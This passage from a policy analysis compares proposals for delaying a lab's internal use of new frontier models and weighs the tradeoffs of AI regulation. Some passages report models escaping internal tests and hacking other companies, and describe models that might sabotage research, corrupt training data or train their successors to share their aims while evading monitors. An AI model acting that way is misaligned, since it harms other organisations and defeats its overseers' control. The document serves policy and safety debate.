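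*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, gives some weight to the argument that a government counting on AI for economic growth should avoid onerous rules, but concludes that frontier systems need tailored regulation. It proposes rules that specify the results companies must achieve and leave the methods to them. Such rules reduce compliance costs but leave companies less certain about what counts as compliance.

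Broad definitions can produce absurd duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered AI with a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and other services. They read its definition of a decision as including the small choices that lead up to the final one. A mid-sized employer that advertised a job on social media might then have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. (Their example is a small business, but they also say the bill exempted small corporations.) A court might have rejected that reading, but a cautious company would have had to plan for it.

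In hiring, a narrow definition of a decision let employers escape the law by adding a reviewer. A definition broad enough to cover every earlier step creates the opposite problem, because lawmakers then have to say which steps are too minor to matter.

Regulators may also lack the staff to use the information they receive. If ten developers each ran 100 versions of their models and reported on every version quarterly, they would send 4,000 reports a year. Ten reviewers working 220 days each would have about half a day per report. MacCarthy and Beier cite a news report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in 2026, so a duty to report every incident could make the serious ones hard to find. Governments can hire more people, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes a concern in Britain that turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator would hamper its work with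 companies.

A narrow rule can therefore do more good than a broad one, even if some activity moves. Suppose public release causes 90 of 100 units of harm, and a regulator has enough staff to halve the harm at that stage. If 30% of the suppressed harm reappears elsewhere, the net reduction is:

45 × (1 − 0.3) = 31.5 units

If the regulator instead spread its staff over every stage and cut harm at each by a quarter, with no displacement, total harm would fall by 25 units. The narrow rule would reduce harm more unless more than about 44% of the harm it suppressed reappeared elsewhere.

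That result depends heavily on how much of the harm release causes. If release caused only 50 of the 100 units, the narrow rule would prevent 17.5 and the broad one would still prevent 25. The incidents of 2026 suggest that internal use and testing cause more harm than lawmakers once assumed, but nobody has measured how much each stage causes. The best argument for narrow rules therefore relies on an estimate that regulators can't make without better information from the stages those rules don't cover.

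### Light duties everywhere, heavy duties at a few points

A compromise would attach light duties to every stage and reserve heavier ones for the activities that matter most. American rules on new chemicals work roughly this way. A company that makes a small quantity of a new chemical purely for research has to review the known health risks and warn anyone who might come into contact with it. To test the market, the company must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state how much it will make and how many people could be exposed. For ordinary commercial manufacture, it must submit a full notice to the agency.

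For AI, the light duties could be to register models above a modest size, keep a log of changes and report serious incidents. The heavy duties, which are outside testing, strict security and limits on use, could begin when a model shows a dangerous capability in testing, gains the power to launch training runs, or is about to be released for download. A company could still avoid the heavy duties by staying just below one of those points, but the regulator could see from its log how close it was.

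The light duties needn't cost much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own purposes. *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly that governments should build strong regulators, with flexible powers and access to information, before they impose heavy rules. It expects the burden on companies to be negligible. That is plausible for a register and a log, but less so if every small developer must keep records to an auditor's standard.

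Another risk is that companies file their reports and nothing else changes, which critics of disclosure rules call "transparency washing". A regulator could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how it will respond to particular findings, such as by ordering an outside test when a model's hacking score passes a set level.

Light duties alone wouldn't always stop displacement. In the earlier example, Tolmer would make $7 million by releasing Heron, after spending $3 million to comply with the rule, or $7.5 million by keeping Heron inside and selling reports. If registration and logging for internal use cost $0.2 million, Tolmer would still make $7.3 million from reports, so it would keep Heron inside, but the regulator would at least know about it. If Heron's hacking ability triggered the full $3 million of duties inside the company as well, Tolmer would make only $4.5 million from reports,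 so it would do better to release the model and comply.

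## Would a waiting period before internal use close the gap?

A waiting period would stop a developer from using its newest model for research for a few weeks or months. After that, the developer could use it as freely as before. Several people proposed such periods in the second half of 2026. The proposals differ in what they forbid, when the wait starts and how long it lasts.

### Amodei's plan

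Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the best-known version on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable but wants the law to slow development down. His main target is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies already do this in modest ways, for example when a model writes code to filter training data. At the extreme, models would build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow.

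The waiting period is meant to be a compromise between these extremes. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quotes much of the plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes most of its other elements:

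- Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
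- The law would block models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

These other rules would do more than the waiting period to close the coverage gap. With only a waiting period, Tolmer could wait 60 or 90 days and then spend years using Plover, the model it never released, to build successors. Evaluators would still be on site during those years under the other rules, and the government could still order Tolmer to stop.

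Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

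### Wang's version

A more detailed design appeared on 11 November. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, sets out a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a particular moment.
2. It sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so the developer can't swap in a different version later, and the auditor doesn't need a copy of the model.
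3. For X days, the developer may test that checkpoint for safety but may not use it internally for anything else.
4. After X days, staff may use it.

X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or among large groups of agents. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early for a specific incident, such as countering a model that was already causing damage. The body that sets the standards would then confirm or revoke the permission.

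Wang's rule restricts almost all internal use, whereas Amodei's restricts only one kind of work. Tolmer's sales team could use a new model on its first day under Amodei's rule but would have to wait under Wang's.

### A public trial and a longer lag

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would add the condition that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use the model for at least 90 days. Patel wouldn't force companies to release anything, and would give them time to build safeguards first. A week earlier, Brinton had proposed a simpler rule that companies could use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton doubted that this would slow development enough by itself, but thought it would do little harm to companies' revenue.

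The AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. The group hopes this would lengthen the period of rapid progress and delay the point at which models could sabotage research or train their successors to share their aims.

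### One model on a calendar

Suppose Tolmer finishes training Curlew, a model far more capable than its earlier ones, on 1 March 2027. Tolmer files Curlew's hash the same day, needs six weeks to make the model safe enough for the public, and releases it on 12 April. To make the versions easier to compare, the table uses 60 days for both Amodei and Wang.

| What Tolmer may do with Curlew | Amodei, 60 days | Wang, 60 days | Patel, 90 days in public | AI Futures, nine months |
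|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 11 April (weeks 1–6) | Anything except improve future models | Safety testing and further training | Anything except build its successor | Anything except AI research |
| 12 to 29 April | Anything except improve future models | Safety testing and further training | Anything except build its successor, while the public uses it | Anything except AI research |
| 30 April to 10 July | Anything | Anything | Anything except build its successor, while the public uses it | Anything except AI research |
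| 11 July to 30 November | Anything | Anything | Anything | Anything except AI research |
| From 1 December | Anything | Anything | Anything | Anything |

Under Anthropic's 14-day version, Tolmer's researchers could start work with Curlew on 15 March.

Only Patel's version makes the date depend on a release. If Tolmer never released Curlew, it could never use Curlew to build a successor. The same would be true of Plover, so Tolmer's engineers would have to stop using it for their main task.

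### How much time would a wait buy?

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

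The delays are modest because, during Curlew's waiting period, Tolmer's researchers keep working with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. If Curlew would let them do in 50 days what takes 60 with the previous model, a 60-day wait sets them back about ten days. Delays then accumulate because each later model also arrives late and has its own waiting period.

Gould and Bostock compare this with Amodei's September essay, which argued that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Neither 37 nor 126 days comes close to that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to a model that nobody can stop, 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. That generously assumes no progress happens during the waits. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer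 wait unless its competitors do. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that even six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland wants a longer wait and thinks that making risks very small would take years of slowdown, probably with China's agreement. The AI Futures Project has also proposed an alternative, a cap on the share of computing power that a company can use to make models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate the cap as similar to or slightly better than a lag. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later.

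A wait could still be worthwhile if it gave testers enough time to find a serious problem. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and METR spent three weeks evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Sixty days is about twice the EU's minimum, but Anthropic's 14 days and Wang's initial 10 are below it. With those shorter waits, a normal evaluation might not find a problem until after staff had started using the model.

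### Where would the activity go?

Wang deliberately lets developers keep training a checkpoint during its waiting period. If filing a checkpoint paused training, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep inventing better training methods during the pause, so capability could jump when training resumed.

Under this rule, saving more versions helps the developer. If Tolmer had filed an unfinished version of Curlew on 1 February, its staff could have used that version from 2 April, four weeks before the finished one. Tolmer also couldn't use extra training to avoid the wait, because the changed weights would have a new hash and need another X days. Wang mentions the option of letting a new checkpoint count its wait from the filing of an earlier, similar one. That would weaken the protection, because Tolmer could file an early version and keep improving it until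 the wait ended.

Training can also produce useful work. Tolmer could use its own unsolved research problems as the tasks in reinforcement learning, keep Curlew's best solutions and describe all of this as training. Amodei's clause would probably forbid this if the solutions improved Tolmer's next model. Wang's might not, because continued training of a checkpoint doesn't count as internal use under it.

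"Safety testing" is another convenient label. An engineer who uses Curlew to write a better test of hacking ability has also written exercises that could teach the next model to hack. Lifland and colleagues avoid having to tell safety research from other research in a separate proposal, which would reserve perhaps 25% of a company's computing for safety. The company would publish all code and results from that computing, with limited exceptions, so any advance in capability would also help its rivals. Publishing would work less well for Curlew's hacking tests, because nobody should publish the most revealing results. Amodei's embedded evaluators could review those in private.

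Testing can be dangerous too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal tests and hacked other companies. Neither a waiting period that allows only testing nor a careful examination of the finished model would have prevented this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models and is preparing to supply embedded evaluators, concludes that outsiders need access throughout development.

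A developer might instead stay just below the capability threshold by improving its models in small steps, like Plover's 20 minor changes. Wang's wording prevents this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, so the small gains add up. A developer that wrongly claimed its model wasn't covered would face a penalty, which Wang doesn't specify. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" needs a similar point of comparison to be enforceable.

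The nine-month lag depends on a date, so Tolmer couldn't avoid it by training slightly weaker models. But it could give an old model better tools or more computing power for each answer. Lifland and Dean mention an alternative lag that allows only models no more capable than those the company trained X months ago. That would limit such upgrades, as long as testers measured the old model with its new tools.

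Some developers would be outside the law. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and an American law wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a four-month delay could use up a third to two-thirds of it if Chinese companies kept their pace. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Amodei would also keep American export controls on China. Neither answer deals with a Chinese developer that makes its own advances, which is partly why Lifland wants an international agreement.

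### Is it safe to let the public go first?

Patel's amendment reverses the usual incentive, because a company that wants to use its best model for research would have to release it, and might do so too early. Some people think the best internal models are already too dangerous to release, since a determined user might trick one into helping to build a biological weapon.

Patel replies that a company which can't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build the next model, and compares using it internally to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby. If the company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, they probably can't catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates this as an argument for taking the lower-stakes risk first.

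This argument is persuasive about models that might disobey, but less so about misuse. A perfectly obedient model could be safe with 50 trusted researchers and very dangerous with a terrorist, so the amendment might stop the researchers from using it until the company had solved a problem they don't pose. Patel would answer that the successor will be even more dangerous, and that the company will have to solve the problem eventually.

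The public might also test a different version from the one doing the research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos to build its successor only if Fable, which has stronger safeguards, had been public. Patel also thinks public versions might sensibly refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. Users could then learn a lot about Fable without finding out how Mythos behaves when it designs a training run. A reluctant company could also technically comply by charging the public $10,000 an answer, unless the law required a minimum amount of use.

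The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warned against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Anthropic's voluntary steps delay all three, but by different amounts. Its researchers can use a new model after 14 days, while the public has to wait until better filters are ready. Under Patel's amendment, the researchers would also have to wait for the filters, and then for another 90 days.

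### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to benefit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw the company's June 2026 call for a slowdown as business strategy. The call came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

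Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges such accusations and replies that Anthropic tries to put "prudence over profit". That is only an assertion, but parts of the plan are hard to explain as capture. Start-ups far from the frontier would be exempt. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted comfortable rules would normally ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes much of Amodei's reasoning but strongly agrees with him about state laws and lawsuits.

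The waiting period could still favour Anthropic, depending on how Congress words it. Requiring every company to wait before using a model much better than its own last one would slow competitors that were catching up and help the leader stay ahead. If the rule applied only to models that advanced the industry's frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day commitment does, the leader would face most of the delays while its competitors caught up.
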